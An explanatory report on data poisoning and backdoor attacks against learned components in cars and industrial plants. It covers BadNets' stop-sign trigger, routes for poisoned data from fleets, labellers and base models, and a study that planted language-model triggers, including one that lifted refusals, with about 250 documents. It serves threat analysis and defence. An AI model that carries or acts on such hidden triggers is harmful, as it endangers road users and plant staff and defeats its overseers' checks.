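# Data Poisoning and Backdoors in Autonomous Vehicles and Industrial Control Systems

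## Data poisoning and backdoors in machines that act on the physical world

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data used to train or tune a component. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that makes a component misbehave when a trigger is present but leaves it working normally on ordinary inputs. The trigger can be an input, an object, a movement or a condition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attack to 2006, against software that detects computer worms, and the first backdoor attack to 2017, against image classifiers. The errors in both cases stayed inside a computer, but in a car or a water plant an error can turn a steering wheel or open a valve.

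### The loop from sensor to actuator

Cars, trains, water plants and industrial robots are cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and act on physical processes. In NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), a public working group convened by the agency defines them more fully as systems that combine computation, communication, sensing and actuation with a physical system to carry out time-sensitive functions. To qualify, a system must make decisions and also measure a physical process, act on it, or both, so a plant monitor that only watches and raises alarms still counts.

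*BADControl*, a paper by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues on attacks against vehicle controllers, divides the loop in an automated car into three computing stages. Perception takes readings from cameras, radar, GPS and lidar (a laser range-finder) and builds a description of other vehicles, pedestrians, lane boundaries, traffic signals, and the car's own position and motion. Prediction and planning estimates where other road users will go and produces a path for the car, often as a series of target positions and speeds. Control converts the path into throttle, braking and steering commands. The actuators carry out the commands, the car moves, and the sensors measure the new situation.

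An industrial plant runs on a similar loop, but the parts have different names. The computers and devices that monitor and control industrial equipment are called operational technology (OT). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a sensor that measures a physical property, a controller that compares the measurement with a target value (the set point) and computes a command, and an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, that changes the process. A supervisory controller sends set points to the local controllers and collects their data, and operators monitor the process on screens. Loops can be nested, so that the result of one sets the target of another, and they repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes.

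Engineers can install learned components at several points in either loop. A learned component is any part whose behaviour is set by data, such as a neural network that recognises road signs. Even a controller with only a few adjustable numbers, or gains, is a learned component if engineers tuned them on recorded runs.

### What a backdoored model does

The standard example is the sign recogniser that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built in *BadNets*, which classified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified stop signs with a yellow square stuck to them as speed-limit signs. They started from a standard object-detection network and a public set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a square about the size of a Post-it note into each copy, and changed the label to "speed limit". Then they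 trained the network on the clean and altered images together, so that it learned to recognise ordinary signs from the clean images and to misclassify stop signs with the square from the altered ones.

Gu and colleagues also stated what such a model has to achieve. Suppose a buyer receives a trained model F′ and tests it on a private set of validation images V, accepting it only if its accuracy A reaches some threshold a. Let F be the model that an honest trainer would have delivered, let P(x) equal 1 when an input x carries the trigger, and let l(x) be the label the attacker wants for that input. The backdoored model then meets two conditions:

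- A(F′, V) ≥ a
- F′(x) = l(x) ≠ F(x) whenever P(x) = 1

The first condition keeps the model in use. The buyer's test images contain no yellow squares, so the test never triggers the exception. The second condition gives the attacker control, but real attacks meet it only some of the time. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of trials with the trigger present that produce the failure the attacker intended. They also report a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker altered or added.

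Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, with these results:

| Network | Average accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Attack success rate on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The yellow-square network's average accuracy was within a point of the clean network's. But all three backdoored networks were less accurate than the clean one on speed-limit signs, the bomb network by 12 points. A buyer who checked each class separately, and not just the average, would have had reason to suspect a problem.

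A success rate also needs a comparison with a clean model, because a sticker can confuse any classifier a little. In a companion experiment, where the attacker wanted any wrong label, yellow squares on the signs lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%, so most of the damage came from the poisoned training rather than the sticker itself.

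The same paper gives its clearest figures on the poisoning rate for an easier task, recognizing handwritten digits. The attack worked when altered images made up 10% of the training set. A higher share made the trigger more reliable but the model less accurate on clean digits, so meeting one of the attacker's two conditions makes the other harder to meet.

The backdoor acts like a second network that detects only the yellow square and overrides the first network when it finds one. The buyer usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network, but can train a single network to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their sign recogniser that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the final layers of a backdoored US model on clean Swedish signs.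 The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a model derived from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The inherited backdoor was weaker than the original, and it lowered accuracy without steering the model to one chosen label.

### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) sorts attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control. Poisoning happens during training. The taxonomy separates data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. Either can plant a backdoor, so "backdoor" and "data poisoning" overlap but don't mean the same thing.

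Unlike other attacks, a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice. Vassilev and colleagues call it the only attack in the literature that needs control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, although they also allow for backdoors that enter through the training code. Burbano and colleagues likewise divide backdoor attacks on vehicles into an offline phase, in which the attacker corrupts the data, and an online phase, in which the attacker produces the trigger on the road. If the attacker poisons a sign recogniser but never gets the trigger, such as a yellow square, in front of a camera, the backdoor has no effect.

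The taxonomy uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that make a model worse overall. Ordinary performance measures usually reveal them because accuracy drops across the board. A recogniser that confused stop signs and speed-limit signs at random would fail the buyer's test. The category is less clear-cut in industry. Some detectors of attacks on industrial control systems retrain on data from the running plant to keep up with slow changes in its signals, and an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor until the detector accepts them as normal. Vassilev and colleagues also class this as availability poisoning, though it makes the detector miss one kind of event and might barely change its overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning is narrower still. It changes the model's output for a few chosen inputs, such as pictures of one particular sign, and needs no trigger.

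The attack most often confused with a backdoor is the adversarial input, which the taxonomy calls evasion. Here the training was honest. The attacker takes the finished model and looks for a change to the input that makes it fail. Researchers have done this with road signs too, using black and white stickers that they designed to mislead a classifier. To a bystander the two attacks look identical, a sticker on a sign and a wrong label, and the difference lies in the model's history. An evasion attacker has to find a pattern that happens to work. A backdoor attacker picks any pattern and trains the model to respond to it, which, as Gu and colleagues point out, can make the sticker less noticeable. They also expected backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial inputs, on the ground that recognising some property of an input and treating it specially is what a neural network is for. (A model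 can also acquire a trigger-like weakness from ordinary data with no attacker involved, a natural trojan, which complicates any search for planted ones.)

Spoofed sensor data can deceive a vehicle even when its model is sound. If an attacker feeds a picture of a speed-limit sign into the camera's data link, the model correctly identifies the sign in a false picture. In the yellow-square case, the model misreads an accurate picture of a stop sign with a square on it. Attackers can also deceive the operators of industrial plants. NIST's types of operational technology incident include sending operators inaccurate information, either to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke a wrong response.

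NIST lists modified or infected software as a separate type. Conventional malicious code is a set of instructions that an analyst can, with effort, find and read, whereas a backdoor such as the yellow-square rule is spread through the numerical weights of a network. The network's program is exactly the one the buyer asked for, and checking that the file arrived unaltered would confirm only that the buyer received what the supplier sent. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies, but note that many AI systems are vulnerable to both conventional and AI-specific attacks. An intruder might well use an ordinary break-in to reach the training data.

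It is harder to judge how likely these attacks are outside a laboratory. Kristopher Reese, who manages a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that models "can be trojaned with relative ease" and that detection can be harder. But Reese was speaking of researchers who already control the training. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs that control. The documented cases they describe involve no vehicles or industrial plants, only a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware classification service, all of which kept learning from material that strangers sent in.

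### What changes when the output moves something

The most obvious difference between these machines and software such as an email filter is how little time there is to correct a mistake. Someone may still find a misfiled email a week later. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, and some industrial control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet such timing requirements reliably, which is one reason for automating the control. A person may therefore have no time to notice a wrong command and reverse it.

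The physical world makes the attacker's work harder as well. A physical trigger, one that exists in the world and reaches the component through its sensors, has to work despite changes in distance, viewing angle and light, and despite the limits of the camera. Gu and colleagues added most of their triggers digitally, scaling each one to the size of the sign in the image but not correcting for the angle of view. In their one physical test, they put a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a backdoor can be triggered through a camera, but it is little evidence of what would happen on a moving car, where the camera sees the sign first as a few pixels and then larger in each frame. Later experiments have tested physical triggers more thoroughly.

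A trigger must also be rare, or someone will notice the fault too early. The description of IARPA's *TrojAI* programme, which Reese manages, requires triggers to be rare in normal operation because frequent failures would make users suspicious. It allows naturally occurring triggers, provided they are present only when the attacker wants the failure. Yellow squares on stop signs fit this description fairly well, but rain would not, because testers would soon notice that the car ran stop signs in wet weather.

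When a sign classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit", the label goes to a planner before the car acts on it. The planner may be able to correct the error, because it may also have a map that marks the junction or may wait for several frames to agree. *BadNets* measured labels on still images, without a planner or brakes, so its 90.3% misclassification rate cannot be used to estimate how often a car would run the sign. A backdoor later in the loop leaves less room for correction. Burbano and colleagues put theirs in the control stage, where the output is already a command to accelerate or steer.

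Monitoring systems are at the other extreme. They generally have no direct connection between sensor and actuator, and a person reads the values and decides what to do. A backdoor in a learned monitor would do harm by suppressing alarms. If a tank were overfilling, for example, the trigger would keep the alarm from sounding, and nobody would know to close the valve.

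## Which deployed components are learned from data

Cars on sale in 2026 contain learned components at nearly every stage between the sensors and the wheels. Industrial plants also use them, mostly to monitor equipment and advise staff. Most public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them. These companies describe in some detail what a model does but seldom mention who may examine it.

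The risk from a backdoor depends partly on who trained the component, because the trainer could have planted one deliberately or passed one on unknowingly from altered data. If the developer retrains the component on data from the field, each update creates another opportunity to introduce a backdoor. If the component's output goes straight to an actuator, a wrong output can cause a wrong movement with no intervening check. An operator who can inspect the weights has more ways to look for a backdoor than one who can at most supply inputs and observe outputs.

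### Detecting objects and predicting movement

The most common learned components in cars are probably the networks that interpret camera images. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the usual arrangement, in which a deep neural network receives an image and returns a list of detections, each with a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Camera perception supports forward collision warning, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian recognition, lane detection, blind-spot detection and parking assistance. Many ordinary cars that cannot drive themselves have several of these features, so an inventory limited to robotaxis would leave out most vehicles that use camera perception.

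Lidar has its own neural networks, which turn a cloud of measured points into three-dimensional boxes around objects. Radar relies more on fixed calculation. It computes distance and speed by applying a Fourier transform to the returning signal, and training data cannot alter that step.

Cars with several kinds of sensor combine their data in one of two ways. In late fusion, each sensor's network works alone, and a rule pairs a lidar bounding box with a camera bounding box if the two overlap by more than a set amount. The output of a backdoored camera network can then conflict with that of a sound lidar network. Early fusion combines the data before the network extracts features, so a single model learns from all the sensors and there is less independent evidence to compare. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can also target the fusion logic, which would make the redundancy a point of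 failure.

The car must also forecast where other road users will go. Khan and colleagues mention ARIMA as one method, a statistical technique that extrapolates from a series of past values. Engineers fit its coefficients to data, so it is a learned component, though it is far simpler than a neural network. Larger driving models now make these forecasts as one of several tasks.

### Driving systems on the road

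Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. At Level 4, the car drives itself within defined conditions without human intervention. The main suppliers differ in how they divide the driving task among models and what they put between a model's output and the brakes.

In *Compound AI* (2025), Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies carmakers with driver-assistance chips and software, describes separate, independently developed models for sensing, planning and acting. It combines them with a set of safety principles called RSS, which engineers specify directly instead of training. Altered training data could therefore change a Mobileye planner without changing the RSS rules.

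Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, joins the stages more closely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out a large model with three main parts:

- A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects.
- A vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge gained partly from text, examines camera data for rare or complicated situations.
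- A decoder takes the results of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

This full model is too big to run in a vehicle. Waymo's engineers adapt it into large "teacher" models. They then train smaller "student" models to reproduce the teachers' behaviour, a process called distillation, and use the student models to drive the cars.

In Waymo's vehicles, a separate onboard layer verifies each generated path before it reaches the controls. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as an independent safety system that checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. It also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, so the layer is itself partly learned. The decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for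 validating them, so the decoder and the safety layer may share some faults. Waymo has not published enough detail to determine how well the layer would work if the main model were backdoored.

The chip company NVIDIA supplies carmakers with driving software called DRIVE AV, which runs two systems in parallel. An end-to-end model, which learns the whole task from sensor data to driving decision, does the core driving, while a "classical" safety stack adds limits and backup checks. NVIDIA trains the model on data about human driving from around the world, and says the design provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The first car to use the software is a production model, the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Its most ambitious function, Level 2 assistance from address to address through city streets, had not yet launched in the US when NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, but was expected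 by the end of the year.

Tesla relies more heavily on the driver. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that uses eight cameras and a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. In *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, Tesla argues that how the network chooses a path is incompatible with rules written for deterministic systems. By then, owners had driven 10.5 billion kilometres with FSD active in North America, China, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. A camera and a torque sensor monitor the driver's attention, and if warnings fail, the car slows to a stop. Tesla also counts automatic emergency braking activations during FSD driving, so emergency braking evidently stays available, though it may depend on some of the same cameras and networks.

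The Chinese carmaker XPENG has gone furthest in removing intermediate steps. Its VLA 2.0 (vision-language-action) combines perception, reasoning and action in one model. Earlier models of this type translated an image into language-based reasoning and then into a driving action, whereas VLA 2.0 goes directly from vision to action. XPENG (2026) says this makes the model faster and more efficient. It may also leave less intermediate output for other software to check. Waymo keeps a structured list of objects and road features inside its model, partly so that a separate system can validate the result.

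XPENG describes VLA 2.0 as supervised, so the driver remains responsible for catching mistakes. The latest version began reaching cars in China on 22 September 2026 (XPENG, 2026). The update gave the on-car model 3.5 times as many parameters and merged it with a vision-language model, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏9月交付41,256台，第三季度累计交付118,390台* (2026), a Chinese news report. Installing it therefore substantially changed the learned component in an existing car.

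### Vision-language models, pilots and plans

Vision-language models are the newest learned components, and their influence on the controls varies a good deal. In Waymo's cars, the model's output serves only as a hint. The company gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. The encoder might detect room to pass, while the vision-language model signals that the car should take another route or turn around. Waymo considers these models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. The faster encoder handles emergencies such as an object that appears from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter", as Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov put it in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

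NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which usually run outside the car, interpret a traffic scene, choose a manoeuvre and generate a written reason for it. NVIDIA describes them as teacher models that run in data centres and that developers can distil into smaller models for the car's computer. Developers can also use Alpamayo to label training data or evaluate other models. In these roles it doesn't send commands to a vehicle, but a fault in it could still affect the models that do.

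Several announced systems are not yet in regular service:

- Einride, a Swedish freight company, will first test Alpamayo in "shadow mode", where the model makes decisions alongside the existing software but does not control the truck. CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks* gives the second half of 2027 for a live road evaluation.
- XPENG's robotaxi is a pilot. XPENG (2026) obtained a licence for demonstration services in Guangzhou on 26 October 2026.
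- Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA are developing a Level 4 system, but Infobae's *Nvidia desarrollará autos sin conductor de nivel 4 con Mercedes-Benz* (2026) found no launch date or first model in their announcement.
- Mobileye was developing a slower layer for reasoning about context in January 2026, as Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reported from the company's earnings call.

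Einride already has a cabless truck in regular service on public roads in Germany, carrying goods for the supermarket chain Lidl. The truck counts as a deployed system, but Alpamayo does not drive it.

### Retraining on data from the road

Most of these developers use data from vehicles in service to improve the next version. Mobileye has supplied more than 230 million vehicles and receives daily uploads from over 8 million, according to its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). The larger figure covers more than 25 years of products, so it includes older designs. Mobileye's Meteor program searches millions of hours of driving for recurring failures, such as small obstacles that blend into the road. It proposes a cause, looks for similar scenes to test the idea, and selects examples for training. Mobileye says the whole sequence runs automatically. A second program, Genario, creates synthetic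 scenes based on the failures Meteor finds, varying the weather, light and position of obstacles.

Waymo retrains its driving model in a similar cycle. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the company's logs, and automatic labelling software sorts the relevant data. The developers then generate better behaviour for the same events, retrain the driving model and test it in simulation. They release the new version only after a safety review. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, but its cars have since driven far more miles without a driver, so driverless trips now supply much of the training data for new versions.

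Tesla's *The Future of Transport* describes FSD's training material as more than 100 years of driving scenarios from a fleet of over six million vehicles. NVIDIA also feeds data from real roads into its training and simulation. These practices improve performance in rare situations, where automated cars most need it. They also mean that companies keep adding to the training set and that software chooses and labels a growing part of it. Whether an outsider could exploit this depends on how data reaches each company and how the company checks it.

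### A controller with three tuned gains

Not every learned component is a large network. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, can run on a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller with only three adjustable numbers. Burbano and colleagues write its rule as follows, in slightly different notation:

u(k) = Kp·e(k) + Ki·Ts·[e(1) + … + e(k)] + Kd·[e(k) − e(k−1)]/Ts

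Here u(k) is the command at time step k, such as an acceleration. The error e(k) is the measured value minus the target, and Ts is the time between steps. The gain Kp sets the response to the present error, Ki to the accumulated error and Kd to the error's rate of change.

Suppose the target gap is 40 metres, the actual gap is 45 metres, and the car is closing on the one ahead at 2 metres per second. The error is then 5 metres, and it is changing at −2 metres per second. If the accumulated error is 10 metre-seconds and the gains are Kp = 0.2, Ki = 0.01 and Kd = 0.3, the command is 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 metres per second squared, a gentle acceleration. If Kd were 0.1 instead, the last term would be −0.2 and the command would be 0.9. The car would accelerate almost twice as hard in the same situation, with the same formula.

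Engineers can choose the gains by hand, or they can compute them from recorded runs of the vehicle. One standard method for the second approach, virtual reference feedback tuning, starts with the response that the designer wants. Software then finds the gains that minimise

‖F(Tdes − TK)r‖² + λ(Kp² + Ki² + Kd²)

where r is the target signal, Tdes describes the desired response, TK describes the response with a given set of gains, and F is a filter. The first term measures how far the controller falls short of the designer's wishes. The second, whose strength depends on λ, discourages large gains. Developers often train neural networks by minimising a sum of the same kind, with an error term and a penalty on large weights. The PID controller has three parameters where a driving model may have billions, but in both cases the data determine their values.

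A component is learned if altering the recordings, while leaving the program's code unchanged, would change how the finished component behaves. By this test, a PID controller is learned if its three gains were computed from those recordings, but not if an engineer derived them from the car's mass and engine power. A control engineer might fairly object that three numbers are too few for the word "learned" to mean much. Two cars could run identical control software, with a learned component in only one of them. Mobileye's RSS rules are not learned, because altering the recordings would not change them.

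A controller's small number of parameters helps the defender. Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that changes to a controller are easier to detect than changes to a network, and anyone with access to the settings can quickly read three gains. But the researchers could still hide a backdoor in a controller by altering its tuning data, because a Kd of 0.1 looks like an ordinary engineering choice and an inspector can't tell from the value which recordings produced it.

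It is hard to say how many such controllers are in use. Burbano and colleagues call PID and a related type, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the workhorses of control engineering in cars, aerospace and industrial automation. An LQR multiplies several errors, such as distance and relative speed, by a table of gains, which engineers can also compute from recorded runs. The researchers say designers "often" rely on data, but they give no figure for production vehicles. The popularity of PID in aircraft autopilots, for instance, is not evidence that any certified autopilot's gains were tuned on recorded flights.

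### Industrial plants, from field devices to office networks

Industrial engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from devices touching the physical process at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, assigns uses of AI to these levels. It describes the uses as a mixture of established and potential ones and names no products, so it shows where learned components can fit but not how many plants have them.

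At level 0, sensors and actuators produce data that engineers can use to train predictive models. Level 1 contains the local controllers, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models. The agencies' examples of their uses are detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. The last two can involve acting on equipment as well as monitoring it. For example, a model in a pumping station might classify a vibration pattern as dangerous and cause the controller to stop a pump. A backdoor in that model could prevent a necessary stop or cause an unnecessary one.

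In the level 2 systems that operators use to supervise one process or production line, predictive models look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert the staff. At level 3, which covers a whole site, models use the historian, a database of past measurements, to estimate when machines will need maintenance, and may also recommend actions to operators. In these cases a person normally decides what to do, but CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses.

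The agencies place large language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant's operational network. They also place AI agents there, programs that can take a series of actions on their own, for tasks such as improving workflow between business and engineering departments. A model that reads exported data cannot control a valve directly, but it could mislead an engineer into changing a set point.

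The agencies' definition of AI includes components that involve no learning, such as ladder logic, a traditional way of programming PLCs with explicit rules, and some safety systems. It also includes statistical models, and the agencies note that plants have used statistical modelling and machine learning for many years. The inventory may therefore include old regression models that forecast demand from past records, but it excludes automation routines with hand-written rules, even new ones.

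### Who trains, checks and can inspect each component

The table lists answers to the four questions for the main deployed components, and for Alpamayo because its weights are open. "Not stated" means the developers or agencies give no answer in the descriptions cited above. Companies that trained their own models are assumed to be able to read the weights.

| Component | Status in 2026 | Who trained it? | Retrained on field data? | What checks its output? | Who can inspect the weights? |
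|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye driver assistance | In service | Mobileye | Yes | Safety rules that are not learned | Mobileye; carmakers' access not stated |
| Waymo driving model | In driverless service | Waymo, partly using Google's Gemini | Yes | A separate layer, itself partly learned | Waymo, which is also the operator |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AV | In the Mercedes CLA; US city driving planned for 2026 | NVIDIA | Yes | A classical safety stack and the driver | NVIDIA; Mercedes's access not stated |
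| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | In service | Tesla | Yes | The driver, with emergency braking available | Tesla; owners' access not stated |
| XPENG VLA 2.0 | In service in China | XPENG | Not stated | The driver | XPENG; Volkswagen's access not stated |
| NVIDIA Alpamayo | Development tool; truck test announced | NVIDIA, then developers who adapt it | Yes, in Einride's plan | No control of the truck in shadow mode | Any developer who downloads it |
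| PID or LQR controller with data-tuned gains | Controllers common; share tuned on data unknown | The control engineers | Depends on the product | Depends on the product; the output is already a command | Anyone with access to the settings |
| Small model in a PLC (level 1) | Present in some controllers | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on the plant | Not stated |
| Fault and maintenance models (levels 2–3) | Typical use | Not stated | Not stated | Staff decide whether to act | Not stated |
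| Language models (levels 4–5) | Typical use | Not stated | Not stated | Staff; usually no direct route to equipment | Not stated |

The entries on checking cover different kinds of protection. Changing the training data does not alter a written rule about minimum distance, but the rule can catch only the dangers its authors foresaw and may depend on a learned model to measure the distance. A learned check can recognise more situations, but it may inherit faults if it shares training data with the component it checks. A driver is independent of both but needs time to notice a problem.

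Access to a model's weights depends largely on whether a company built the model or bought it. Waymo built the model it operates, so its staff can inspect it with any method they choose. A carmaker that buys a finished driving system may have to negotiate for the same access. Volkswagen will face this issue as the first outside customer for XPENG's VLA 2.0, and plant operators face it whenever they buy a controller with a built-in model.

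Alpamayo is the only driving model in the table with openly available weights, and NVIDIA now licenses the whole family for commercial use. Developers can therefore examine it as closely as NVIDIA can. The car, however, would run a smaller student model distilled from Alpamayo, with different weights. To inspect that model, a fleet operator would need access from the company that distilled it.

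## How poisoned data or a poisoned model could get in

Many people and organisations contribute to a learned component before it reaches a vehicle or a plant. Cars or instruments record data, people or software label it, and engineers train a model on it, often starting from a model that another organisation published. A software update then delivers the trained model. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps, but the access required ranges from owning a car to working for the manufacturer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, concluded that no single organisation can practically vet all the public data and third-party models it relies on.

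### Recordings from vehicles

Contributing data requires the least access. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who either owns a self-driving car whose maker collects recordings or publishes a dataset that the maker uses. The attacker submits lidar recordings with altered labels, without access to the training process or to other contributors' clean data. However, the attacker must know the design of the victim's model in order to prepare the recordings on a similar one. Someone must also place the trigger object on the road later.

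How easily an attacker can poison driving data depends heavily on who labels it. Zhang and colleagues assume that car owners usually draw the boxes around objects in their own recordings. Waymo processes its logs with its own labelling software, so an attacker who controlled only the sensor data would have to fool that software too. Systems that learn by imitating drivers are more exposed, because the recorded steering and braking serve as the label. An attacker who compromised the data logger, the device that stores what the car sensed and did, could falsify both the scene and the response to it.

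A manufacturer has some chance of noticing poisoned data if it checks whether the logged motion agrees with the video and whether other cars behaved the same way on the same road. NVIDIA applied broadly similar filters to the training data for Cosmos 3, its family of models that interpret and generate video for robots and vehicles. The model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), lists invalid paths, physically implausible interactions and unsafe control sequences among the problems the company looked for.

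Many uploads probably never reach a training set. Mobileye, for instance, selects recordings that show recurring failures. But a scene staged by an attacker may look like the rare events the software is searching for. Retraining does not remove a false recording from the archive, because each new version trained on the archive learns from it again.

### Suppliers, labellers and public datasets

Companies also train on data they did not collect. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA lists 340 million samples of YouTube video and 100 million from the public image collection COYO-700M, alongside private sets from the dashcam company Nexar and the robot maker AgiBot. Anyone can post a video on YouTube, but they cannot control whether NVIDIA picks it or how NVIDIA describes it. A commercial supplier, or an intruder in its systems, could insert poisoned data more reliably because the customer has already agreed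 to use the supplier's data.

Zhang and colleagues point out that lidar developers often use public datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes. If someone altered the hosted copy of an established dataset, researchers could detect the change by comparing that copy with the ones they already hold. This comparison would not detect poisoning by the publisher before the first release, because every copy would contain the poisoned data.

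Software now does most of the labelling in some projects. NVIDIA's technical paper *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes more than 10,000 driving videos that people labelled with the driving decision and its causes, and about 1.1 million more that vision-language models then labelled. A dishonest annotator could mislabel only the videos assigned to them, whereas a backdoored labelling model could mislabel any of the 1.1 million in which its trigger appears. The attacker would therefore also need some control over the footage.

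NVIDIA's researchers also used an AI judge, Google's Gemma 4, to score general training examples from 1 to 5 on whether the answer was correct, complete and faithful to the image. For the first stage of training, they kept examples that scored at least 2 on all three measures, which was 78% of the data. For fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to particular tasks, they required a 5 on each and kept 46%. This filter would probably reject a stop sign labeled "speed limit", but it would accept an example whose label matches the scene, even if an attacker had chosen that scene to teach the model something harmful.

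### A share of the data or a fixed number of samples

How practical these routes are depends on how much data the attacker must poison. If an attack works only when poisoned samples make up a certain share of the training set, the attacker must poison more samples as the dataset grows. But if the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned samples, whatever the size of the dataset, collecting more clean data gives little protection.

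*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

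The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

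Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

The figure of 250 does not carry over to cameras or lidar. A trigger phrase has the same characters every time, but a physical trigger's appearance varies, so the model would probably need more varied examples to learn it. Producing gibberish is also simpler than swerving at a particular moment, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. It is also unclear what should count as one example, since a single drive produces thousands of nearly identical frames. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language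 model into a product.

Even if attacks on sensor data do require poisoning a certain share of the training data, an attacker may be able to supply that share. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the model card for the newest of the company's open driving models, lists about 115,000 hours of driving video as training data. One car could record 0.1% of that, 115 hours, in a few weeks. A supplier could provide more. Nexar's roughly 24,000 videos of collisions, hard braking and similar events make up about 1% of the 2.2 million samples that NVIDIA used to fine-tune the reasoning part of Cosmos 3.

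### Base models from other organisations

Developers can save a great deal of computing by starting from an existing model. The first Alpamayo model uses NVIDIA's own Cosmos-Reason to interpret images and text, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Later versions go back to Qwen3-VL, an open-weight vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

- **Alpamayo 1.5 (March 2026):** Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct → Cosmos-Reason2 → Alpamayo 1.5
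- **Alpamayo 2 Super (August 2026):** Qwen3-VL 32B → Cosmos 3 Super → Alpamayo 2 Super

The first line combines two NVIDIA model cards, *Cosmos-Reason2-8B* and *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The second combines the *Cosmos 3* paper with the NVIDIA card for Alpamayo 2 Super. Qwen3-VL also generated about 1.1 billion captions for the Cosmos 3 training data, so Alibaba's model influenced Cosmos 3 through labels as well as weights. InfoQ (2026) reported that NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, GR00T N1.6, builds on Cosmos too. However, NVIDIA trained the language model for Cosmos 3 Edge, the smallest version, from scratch instead of starting from outside weights.

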